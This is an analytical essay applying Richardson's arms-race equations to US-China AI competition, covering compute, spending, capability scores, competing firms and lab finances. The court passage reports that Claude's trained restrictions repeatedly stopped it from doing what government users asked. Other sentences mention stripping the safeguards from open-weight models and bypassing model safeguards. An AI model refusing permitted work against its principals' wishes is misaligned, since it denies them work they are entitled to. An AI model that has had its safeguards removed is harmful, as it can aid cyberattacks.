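Spending can be measured in dollars, and large companies publish theirs. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips, while Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years. The annual ratio is 37 to 1, but it compares four companies with one. The Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of $70 billion for all Chinese cloud providers in 2025. The American plans are about nine times that forecast, which probably overstates the gap because the American figure is for a later year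 and spending was growing fast.

Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion, less than half of what the four companies plan to spend. The first figure covers money that investors put into AI companies and the second covers money that cloud companies put into buildings and chips, and adding the two would count some of it twice. Neither includes government spending on military AI.

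Spending also mixes prices with quantities. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, a flat budget buys 41% more compute each year. In a more extreme case from Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so a lab could have cut its budget by 99% without losing capability.

Prices differ between countries too. The Institute for Progress estimates that a Chinese lab limited to H200-generation chips could build a training supercomputer as good as an American one for 50% more. Suppose that controls raise the price China pays for chips by 50% and that it buys 20% fewer as a result. Its spending would rise by 20%, so an American official who tracked only the budget would think China was speeding up even though it was buying less compute.

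Despite these problems, spending suits one part of Richardson's equations very well, the fatigue term. Fatigue comes from the cost of the buildup, so an analyst who wants to know whether shareholders or taxpayers will demand a stop has to look at total spending, whatever its source.

### Scoring capability

Governments fear what a rival's AI can do, but capability has no natural unit. Evaluators give many models the same tests and work backwards to a score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model a capability c and each task a difficulty d, and assumes that the chance of success is:

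p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − c))

A model solves a task half the time when c equals d. CAISI finds the values that best fit the test results and stretches the scale so that 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of success by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.)

When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The difference in success rates almost disappears on easy tasks. DeepSeek's model scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on a set of school mathematics problems, but they scored 44% and 78% on translating software from one programming language to another.

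CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be about eight months behind the frontier (the best models at the time), while DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests before it knew the results and included some that developers could not have seen in advance. But CAISI is an American body evaluating a rival's model, and according to NIST, the AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, so the evaluation is itself an American reaction to China.

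The lag also depends on which skill is measured. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model released in June with earlier American ones. Overall, the Chinese model performed like an American one released six months earlier, in December 2025, but in hacking it performed like one released four months earlier, in February. A government worried about cyberattacks would have reason to use the shorter lag.

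Capability estimates go out of date within weeks. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Six days later, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead, which some experts had put at three years or more in 2022, seemed to have shrunk to weeks. Two days after that, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test by the American and British governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. That result is uncertain because, as NIST notes, the estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

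Longer data series give steadier measurements. Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 points. On this index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Points don't convert to months at a fixed rate, because progress comes in jumps. Soon after a jump, a model can be many points behind but only a few months behind. In another comparison, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed ones in early 2026. At the frontier's average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months.

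Percentages are the least reliable way to describe the gap between American and Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that the gap between the two countries' top models has almost closed, and Caixin gives the report's figure as 2.7%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage gap is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which scales like CAISI's lack. DeepSeek's model scored 37% below GPT-5.5, but if CAISI added 10,000 points to every score and every task's difficulty, its predictions would stay the same and the gap would shrink to 4%.

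### The same rivalry in seven figures

| Measure | American lead over China | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production in 2026, against Huawei alone | 43 to 111 times | Institute for Progress, in Hudson Institute |
| Planned capital spending, four companies against Alibaba | 37 times | Brookings |
| National compute | 9 times | Parrack |
| National compute | 7 times | Hoover Institution |
| Best models, in time | 6 to 9 months | Hoover Institution |
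| DeepSeek V4 Pro, in time | 8 months | CAISI |
| Best models, in test scores | about 3% | China Daily |

The choice of measure changes the reactions that Richardson's equations predict. Suppose that A has 10 units and that k = 0.1 for both sides, so each side adds a tenth of the other's level every year. If they measure compute and A leads 9 to 1, B has 1.1 units and A adds 0.11 units a year. If they measure test scores and A leads by 3%, B has 9.7 units and A adds 0.97, almost nine times as much. B adds 1 unit a year in both cases, because A's level is the same, but that is about 90% of B's own level under compute and about 10% under test scores. Relative to its own level, the follower therefore reacts far more strongly than the leader if they measure compute, but the two react about equally if they measure test scores.

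### From compute to research speed

A country can have nine times as much compute as its rival while its models are only a few months ahead, because neither a country's total compute nor a lab's share of it turns directly into progress.

Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a leading Chinese lab. This is much less than the national ratio because the American lab's share of its country's compute is only about 40% as large as the Chinese lab's. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore thinks 3.5 times the compute gives something like 1.9 times the research speed, if the two labs' models are equally capable.

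This is close to a square root, since √3.5 is 1.87. If the square root held generally, doubling a lab's compute would make its research 1.4 times as fast. An American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's speed with 29% of its own compute. Using 57% would give it twice the Chinese lab's compute and 1.4 times its speed, leaving 43% for safety and security. Parrack argues from this that the United States has room to slow down. But one rough estimate cannot establish a general rule, and his figures would change if China pooled its compute in a single project.

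Running finished models is different, because nine times the compute runs about nine times as many copies. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for everything else:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 17

The calculation allows for only one American lab matching China's research. If four competing labs each did so, the ratio would be 14.

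A similar calculation converts a lead in compute into months. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, and at that pace it takes 11 months to grow 3.5-fold. Better algorithms also halved the compute needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months. Together the two trends double a developer's effective compute every 3.6 months, so a lab with the same algorithms as its rival but 3.5 times less compute would be about six and a half months behind. That falls within Wang's six to nine months, though partly by luck, since the trend in image recognition may not hold for today's models.

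### The access effect and the performance effect

Hardware and algorithms keep improving, so a given capability gets cheaper each year and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They distinguish it from the performance effect, where the same budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders benefit too.

Suppose A spends nine times as much as B, and efficiency doubles every year for both. After a little over three years, B can build what A has now, but by then A has advanced by the same factor. A's lead in time therefore stays constant.

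Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that spending is constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that each developer uses only models it trained itself. The last assumption fits China badly, because the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent that this is true, a capability score for B partly measures A's work, and A's progress raises B's level directly, even if B is not alarmed.

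The lead can also shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. By the early 2000s, handwriting software could identify over 99% of the digits in a standard test. After that, extra compute barely improved the leaders' scores, and others could catch up. In other areas a tiny lead may be decisive, as in high-speed trading, where the firm with a slightly faster program takes the profit.

The right measure of capability for the reaction term depends on the military use of AI. If the danger is that B's models can help design a biological weapon, the term should use B's absolute capability. A should care whether B has reached that level, and an eight-month lead for A only delays the problem. In a contest between attacking and defending software, the term should use the difference between the two sides, because A should care which side is better and perhaps how small the gap is.

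### How the scale can create a runaway

Switching from compute to its logarithm can turn a stable race into a runaway in Richardson's equations. Switching from chips to thousands of chips cannot, because it divides x, y and g by a thousand but leaves k and a unchanged.

Suppose a country's compute grows as e^(0.5t), which means that it doubles about every 17 months. Suppose also that capability is the natural logarithm of compute, a plausible assumption given that large multiples of compute tend to buy modest improvements. The last column uses CAISI's formula to show how such a model would do on a fixed test whose tasks all have a difficulty of 5:

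| Year | Compute | Capability (logarithm of compute) | Share of the test solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 12 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 10 | 148 | 5 | 50% |
| 15 | 1,808 | 7.5 | 92% |
| 20 | 22,026 | 10 | 99% |

An analyst who repeated Richardson's exercise of plotting yearly growth against the level would get a different answer from each measure. Growth in compute rises with the level at a slope of 0.5, so the country seems to be in a runaway arms race. The logarithm of compute grows by 0.5 every year, so the slope is zero. Reaction and fatigue then seem to cancel out or not to exist, and grievance seems to account for all the growth. Growth in the test score slows after year 10, so the race appears to be settling at a resting point.

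Compute, spending and capability are three measures of the same AI systems. The straight line in Epoch AI's capability index is therefore weak evidence that AI competition is under control, just as the exponential growth of training compute is weak evidence that it is not. More test results would not settle the question, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale the evaluators chose. An analyst would need to know how the harm a country fears grows with its rival's compute, which nobody has measured.

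### Matching the variable to the question

Spending is the best measure of how long a side can bear the cost, and compute is the best measure of how much AI it could build or run in the next year or two. Capability in the relevant skill, such as hacking, is the best guide to the threat at a given moment, provided someone other than the developer measures it. Compute is the easiest of the three to control, which makes it the natural variable for a treaty or an export rule.

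Richardson's equations ask one variable to do all of these jobs. Real governments mix them. After Kimi K3's test scores alarmed Washington, for example, American officials reviewed China's access to rented chips. A simple version of this behaviour has each side accumulate compute but react to the logarithm of its rival's:

dx/dt = k ln y − ax + g

With a = 0.3, g = 2 and k = 0.4 for both sides, the original equations had no resting point, but the new version has a stable one at 9.7 units. The two values of k are not strictly comparable, because one is per unit of compute and the other per unit of its logarithm. Even so, raising k tenfold in the new version, to 4, still gives a resting point, at about 62. No value of k produces a runaway, because the alarm term grows more slowly than the fatigue term. This protection would disappear if AI removed the fatigue term, and it would be weaker if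 capability rose in sudden steps, which Pilz and colleagues note sometimes happens when a slightly larger model acquires a new skill.

The United States and China may judge each other by different measures. Brookings describes China's policymakers as more interested in efficiency and in spreading AI through the economy than in a single race to AGI, so they may judge the United States by how much AI it can run. Chinese AI companies openly complain about their shortage of chips, while American officials worry about how close Chinese models have come to their own country's. If each government uses the measure on which its rival looks strongest, China will react to a rival with nine times its compute, and the United States will react to a rival whose models are almost as good as its own.

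## Private companies as the ones who race

Companies decide how many chips to buy and which models to train. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) contrasts AI with earlier military technologies, which governments paid for to meet security needs. Industry pays for most AI and builds it for civilian use. As a result, customer demand adds to the constant term in Richardson's equations, and competing firms increase the number of sides that react.

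### Commercial demand

Demand for chatbots and coding tools belongs in the grievance term g, although no grievance lies behind it. Suppose commercial demand adds 2 units a year to each side in the worked example, so that g rises from 2 to 4:

4/(0.3 − 0.1) = 20

Each side's resting level doubles, although neither has become more hostile. Wallace's definition would exclude this growth because military competition did not cause it. But an observer who saw only the levels might conclude that the two states had grown more afraid of each other, since raising k from 0.1 to 0.2 with g still at 2 also gives a resting level of 20.

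Commercial growth can still intensify the rivalry, because each side reacts to what the other has, no matter who paid for it. If only A has the extra demand, A settles at 17.5 units and B at 12.5. B's customers and grievances haven't changed, but it builds 2.5 more units because A's customers bought more AI. If the threat share were 0.5 on both sides, B would add only 1.1 units.

Constant demand is part of g, which does not affect stability, so it cannot cause a runaway. But if better AI attracts more customers, part of demand depends on a side's own level and belongs in the own-level coefficient n.

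To tell a market boom from a race between states, an analyst needs events that affect only one of them. If American companies were building in response to China, their spending should rise when China expands its military AI, even if customers buy no more. If they were following the market, it should fall in a recession, whatever China does. In the example, suppose B loses 5 of its 20 units. A then builds 0.5 fewer units a year if extra demand explains the level of 20, and 1 fewer if a stronger reaction to B does. If commercial customers disappeared instead, A would build 2 fewer units a year in the first case and no fewer in the second.

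Spending in both countries can rise together even if neither is reacting to the other. A worldwide increase in demand for AI would raise both totals at once, and an analyst who fitted Richardson's equations to them could still find a positive k. Smith's objection about responses to a third party applies here, with the world market as the third party.

A government and an investor might read the same AI release differently, as two Chinese models show. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Both were near the frontier when released, so a government worried about Chinese capability had reason for alarm both times. But DeepSeek charged far less than its American competitors, while Moonshot priced Kimi K3 as a frontier product. Investors took DeepSeek's release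 as news about demand for compute and repriced shares in chip makers and in companies that finance data centres. AI companies need investors' money to keep building, although a change in share prices is not itself a change in spending.

### More than two firms

With N identical firms that each react to all the others, the equation for one firm is:

dx/dt = k × (total of the other firms' levels) − ax + g

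When the firms are level, the others' total is (N − 1)x. The resting point is therefore g/(a − (N − 1)k), and the levels settle only if:

a > (N − 1)k

The table uses a = 0.3, k = 0.1 and g = 2, with every firm starting from nothing:

| Number of firms | Resting level of each | Level after ten years | Level after twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 20 | 12.6 | 17.3 |
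| 4 | none | 20 | 40 |
| 5 | none | 34.4 | 127.8 |

Three firms level off, four each add 2 units a year indefinitely, and five grow at an accelerating rate. The rows differ only in the number of firms, and every firm is equally competitive.

This isn't visible in national totals. If a country's firms react only to one another, its total grows as if n were (N − 1)k − a, which is +0.1 for five firms. A foreign analyst would see a runaway build-up even though the country was not reacting to anyone abroad.

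Reactions to domestic and foreign competitors also add up. Three firms that ignored foreign competitors would settle, and so would two countries with one firm each. But with three firms in each country, n is −0.1, and if each country as a whole also builds 0.1 units a year for every unit the other has, the two effects cancel and neither country stops building.

This assumes that a firm reacts to the sum of its competitors' AI capability. If it reacts only to the strongest competitor, the number of firms no longer affects the condition, and identical firms settle at 10 units each whether there are two or twenty. A company has reason to watch the leader if it wants to sell the best model, and to worry about all its competitors if it has to outbid them for chips and engineers.

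### Whom the laboratories react to

Release dates suggest that the American laboratories watch one another closely. In February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI and Anthropic go head-to-head with same-day AI model launches*, 2026). Neither company could have trained its model in response to the other's launch that day, so at most, one of them changed its release date.

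A few months earlier, Google released Gemini 3 shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) says Google's release "kicked off" the others. The order of the releases is documented, but the causal claim is an analyst's inference. S&P Global also credits Opus 4.5 with helping Anthropic regain the lead on some benchmarks, which fits the idea that firms measure themselves against the leader.

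Companies do mention China, often when they want something from Washington. Ferguson quotes Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as arguing that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The committee raised more than $125 million in a year. Ferguson also quotes a May 2026 statement in which Anthropic urged policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by restricting China's access to American compute and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models.

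Both positions would help the companies that back them, since one means fewer rules and the other means weaker competitors. The companies may also sincerely fear China. But such statements are better evidence of which arguments persuade American officials than of what determines how fast a laboratory works.

Investors are another source of pressure. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) reported in February that the cost of competing was pushing OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to sell shares to the public. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that by July Anthropic had filed its paperwork and was in a tight race with OpenAI to list. A company about to go public has reason to show that its model is at least as good as its competitor's, regardless of what China is doing.

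A company's motives are harder to judge when it holds a model back. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, it gave access to more than 50 large organisations, along with $100 million in credits. OpenAI was not among them and immediately proposed a different approach. Ferguson interprets the programme as a threat to Anthropic's competitors, disguised as a precaution. The membership list and OpenAI's response are facts, but a company that sincerely feared misuse might have done the same as Anthropic.

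Chinese companies face different pressures. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. But Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, attributed the wider Chinese focus on efficiency and adoption partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of compute and capital. American chip controls are partly responsible for the compute shortage, so a state can influence its rival's companies even when those companies are not trying to match it.

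This is reasonable evidence that American laboratories react to one another, including when the four biggest all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. It is much weaker evidence that they react to the Chinese state. None of it gives a value for k, because a launch date does not show how much more a company built in response to its competitor.

### How far governments control the companies

Richardson's equations treat a country as one decision-maker. In 2026 the American government twice tried to impose its will on Anthropic, with different results.

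The first dispute was over military use. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

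In August, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful. She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Pentagon official Emil Michael replied that the company was still designated (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

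On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority opinion relies on the control that a maker keeps over its model. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had good grounds to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed.

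On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

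So far, the government has established that it can refuse to buy Claude and stop its contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it has not made Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. The exclusion reduced the AI that American forces could use without changing the total amount of AI in the country, so a Chinese planner who counted everything Anthropic owned as part of the American arsenal would have overestimated what those forces could use.

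The second attempt was quicker and more effective. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could not block only those users, so it switched both models off for all customers. An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented.

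The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the order. Access returned after about two weeks, and Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

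These episodes suggest that the American government can stop a company more easily than it can direct one. The June order took effect within hours, but it covered access to two finished models and did not bar Anthropic from training the next one. In Richardson's terms, the government can quickly remove part of x from use, but it does not choose how fast x grows.

The Chinese state appears to have more influence over the direction of AI development. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), it sets research programmes and standards and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs at scale. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that China's State Council called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also reports that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help leading developers bear heavy losses.

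That evidence comes from an American committee that wants Congress to respond, and it concerns money and goals more than individual decisions. It is also unclear from a subsidy what the state is reacting to. The money belongs in the reaction term if Beijing pays because American AI is advancing, but in g, with commercial demand, if it would pay anyway to modernise Chinese industry.

### Chinese models in American products

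Richardson's equations assume that arms serve the side that built them. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published findings that contradict this assumption for AI. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry, begun in April, into how American companies build Chinese open-weight models into their products. The companies included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

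Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day the models help with about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their use of the models does not appear in trade or licensing figures.

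Suppose A has 12 units of AI and B has 8, and B publishes 4 of its units for anyone to use. A can then use 16 units while B still has 8, so A goes from having 1.5 times as much as B to having twice as much. By this count, China's open-weight models strengthen the United States. Capability also moves from the United States to China. According to the committees, Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy American models.

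The committees worry that the benefit will not last. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months. But a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it, so a cut-off would mainly deprive it of later versions. Dependence on a model is therefore less dangerous than dependence on imported fuel, but the danger increases the faster models improve.

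The same models can also be used as weapons. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a report by an American developer that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. A better Chinese model may therefore raise both the threat share and the benefit to American companies, so it could either strengthen or weaken an American reaction.

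Congress has mostly responded to the threat. In September it advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The committees' report goes further and recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). Here a state is reacting to its rival's AI, partly because American companies chose the cheaper product.

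### Arms makers before 1914

Private companies were also central to the arms build-up before 1914. Krupp made guns and armour plate in Germany, one of the four countries in Richardson's data. Vickers and Armstrong built warships in Britain, which Richardson's data did not cover. All three companies sold abroad. British battleships carried armour made under licence using Krupp's process, so German technology protected the British fleet. Similarly, Nvidia now sells chips to Chinese buyers with the US government's permission.

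The arms makers lobbied too. Krupp helped finance the German Navy League, which campaigned for a larger fleet. In Britain, H. H. Mulliner, the head of Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the government that Krupp was expanding its capacity, and his warnings contributed to the naval scare of 1909. Like Leading the Future, these companies cited a foreign rival to argue for policies that suited their business.

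Private ownership, foreign sales and lobbying are therefore not new, and Richardson's equations fitted the pre-war budgets despite all three. The arms makers differed from AI companies in who their customers were. Krupp also made railway tyres, but only governments bought battleships and heavy guns, so demand for these weapons came from the fears and grievances that the equations include. Most of that demand appeared in military budgets, which Richardson measured.

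The battleship trade depended completely on states. Brazil ordered the *Rio de Janeiro* from Armstrong, ran short of money and sold the unfinished ship to the Ottoman Empire, because only another government could buy it. The British government seized it for the Royal Navy in August 1914. Anthropic, by contrast, was still fighting the Pentagon in court in May 2026 when private investors valued it at $965 billion, nearly five thousand times the value of its Pentagon contract.

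## Money: whether AI pays for itself or tires its builders

Investors valued Anthropic at almost a trillion dollars because they expected its AI to earn money, whereas nobody expected a battleship to earn money. If AI earns enough to pay for more AI, the fatigue term in Richardson's model shrinks, and the race can stop settling at a stable level well before that term reaches zero.

### The burden of arms in the Cold War

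Arms take steel, engineers and taxes away from other uses. In April 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower said that one heavy bomber cost as much as a modern brick school in more than 30 cities. By then the Korean War had pushed American defence spending to about 14% of national output. The share was about 9% in 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War. It was under 5% in 1979 and about 6% in the mid-1980s.

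The Soviet Union spent a larger share of its output on its military than the United States did. The CIA estimated that share at 6 to 8% until 1976, when it raised the estimate to 11 to 13% because it had concluded that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had thought, so the same weapons cost the country more. By the 1980s its estimate was 15 to 17%. The CIA also thought the Soviet economy was little more than half the size of the American one, so matching American spending took almost twice the share of output.

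The burden of military spending restrained both the United States and the Soviet Union. After the Korean War, Eisenhower cut the army and relied on nuclear weapons, partly because they were cheaper. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet purchases of new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, and in December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted resources for the civilian economy, announced a cut of 500,000 troops. But how soon a country tires of the spending depends on whether the people paying can refuse, as well as on the amount. Soviet citizens could not vote against it, and their country had borne more than twice the American burden for years before Gorbachev's announcement.

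Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, cites a draft paper for a Brookings conference that puts AI infrastructure investment at $10.3 trillion through 2032, or 3.6% of American output a year. As a share of output, that is more than half of American military spending in the mid-1980s, and more than the country spent on building its railways, highways or electric grid. Unlike military spending, AI investment comes from people who chose to pay for it and expect their money back.

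### What reinvestment does to the race

Suppose each unit of AI in the worked example earns income, and its owner reinvests enough of that income to add 0.25 units a year. The own-level coefficient n then rises from −0.3 to −0.05. It still slows growth slightly, but the reaction coefficient of 0.1 now outweighs it, so the levels no longer settle. If both sides are steady at 10 units when the income starts, they reach 42 after ten years and 96 after twenty.

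Smaller amounts of reinvestment move the resting point without removing it. If r is the growth that each unit pays for, the resting level is:

g/(a − r − k) = 2/(0.2 − r)

Reinvestment of 0.1 doubles the resting level to 20 units and 0.15 doubles it again to 40. At 0.2 there is no resting level.

Reinvestment also makes the threat share more important. In the original example, the race levels off even if each government treats all of its rival's AI as a threat. With r at 0.25, it levels off only if each treats less than half of its rival's AI as a threat.

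All this assumes that the money comes from AI's customers, but AI companies can also get money from their other businesses and from investors. Google can pay for data centres out of its advertising profits. Those profits don't grow because Google has more AI, so they belong in g and cannot cause a runaway. Loans and share sales are harder to classify. Investors may provide more as a company's AI improves, and while they do, their money has the same effect on n as income from customers. But they are paying for income they expect later. If they lose confidence, n falls to what customers alone can support, and repaying the loans lowers it further.

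Only income from AI can therefore permanently remove the limit that costs place on its builders. Growth figures alone don't show whether that income or other money is funding the growth, so an analyst also needs to check the builders' accounts.

### The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known AI laboratories, had very different third quarters in 2026. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's revenue, and *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives its operating loss, which includes pay in shares. Anthropic published its own figures before selling shares to the public, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarises them.

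| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | about $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Share of costs that revenue covered | 43% | 97% |

Anthropic counts as revenue the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, so the real gap in sales is probably smaller than it looks. This accounting difference is too small to explain the gap in losses.

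OpenAI's revenue is growing faster than its costs, but its losses are growing too. Dina reports that the company's operating loss, measured more narrowly than in the table, fell from 150% of revenue in the second quarter to 109% in the third, but rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts the total loss for 2025 at about $38.5 billion, which must include large charges beyond the $34 billion of spending. The company expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, about 80% above its earlier forecast. In 2027 it expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion, but it still expects to spend $40 billion more than it takes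 in.

Anthropic is much closer to financing itself. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, followed by an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company attributing the loss to $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and to a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Without that charge, the company would have made a profit.

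Anthropic's spending commitments, however, are much larger than its profits. It has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Customers could pay for this if sales keep growing, but Anthropic signed the contracts before it had the customers. In November it also raised more than $100 billion by selling shares. Anthropic comes closer than any other lab to living on AI income, but it still relies on expected future income to grow.

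### The cloud companies' cash

Much of the hardware belongs to larger companies that rent it out. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan up to $828 billion of capital spending in 2026, while the United States spends about $1 trillion on defence. Not all of the companies' capital spending is for AI. About a third of Amazon's in the third quarter went to businesses other than its cloud.

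These companies could once pay for such projects from their existing profits, but that source is running low. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that the combined free cash flow of the four largest, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over twelve months. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than their businesses brought in. Growth is also slowing in some of the older businesses that pay for AI. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reports that sales at Amazon's own online stores rose by only 2% and that Google's advertising grew at its slowest rate in five quarters.

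The companies are borrowing and selling shares to make up the difference, and some of their obligations don't look like ordinary debt. Meta is paying for 20% of two data-centre projects that will cost $41 billion, and will then rent the finished buildings. Alphabet has promised future purchases worth $924 billion.

Shareholders have begun to object to AI spending, much as Richardson's taxpayers objected to the cost of arms. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of worries about AI spending. So far the objections have had little effect. Amazon and Alphabet both plan to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion.

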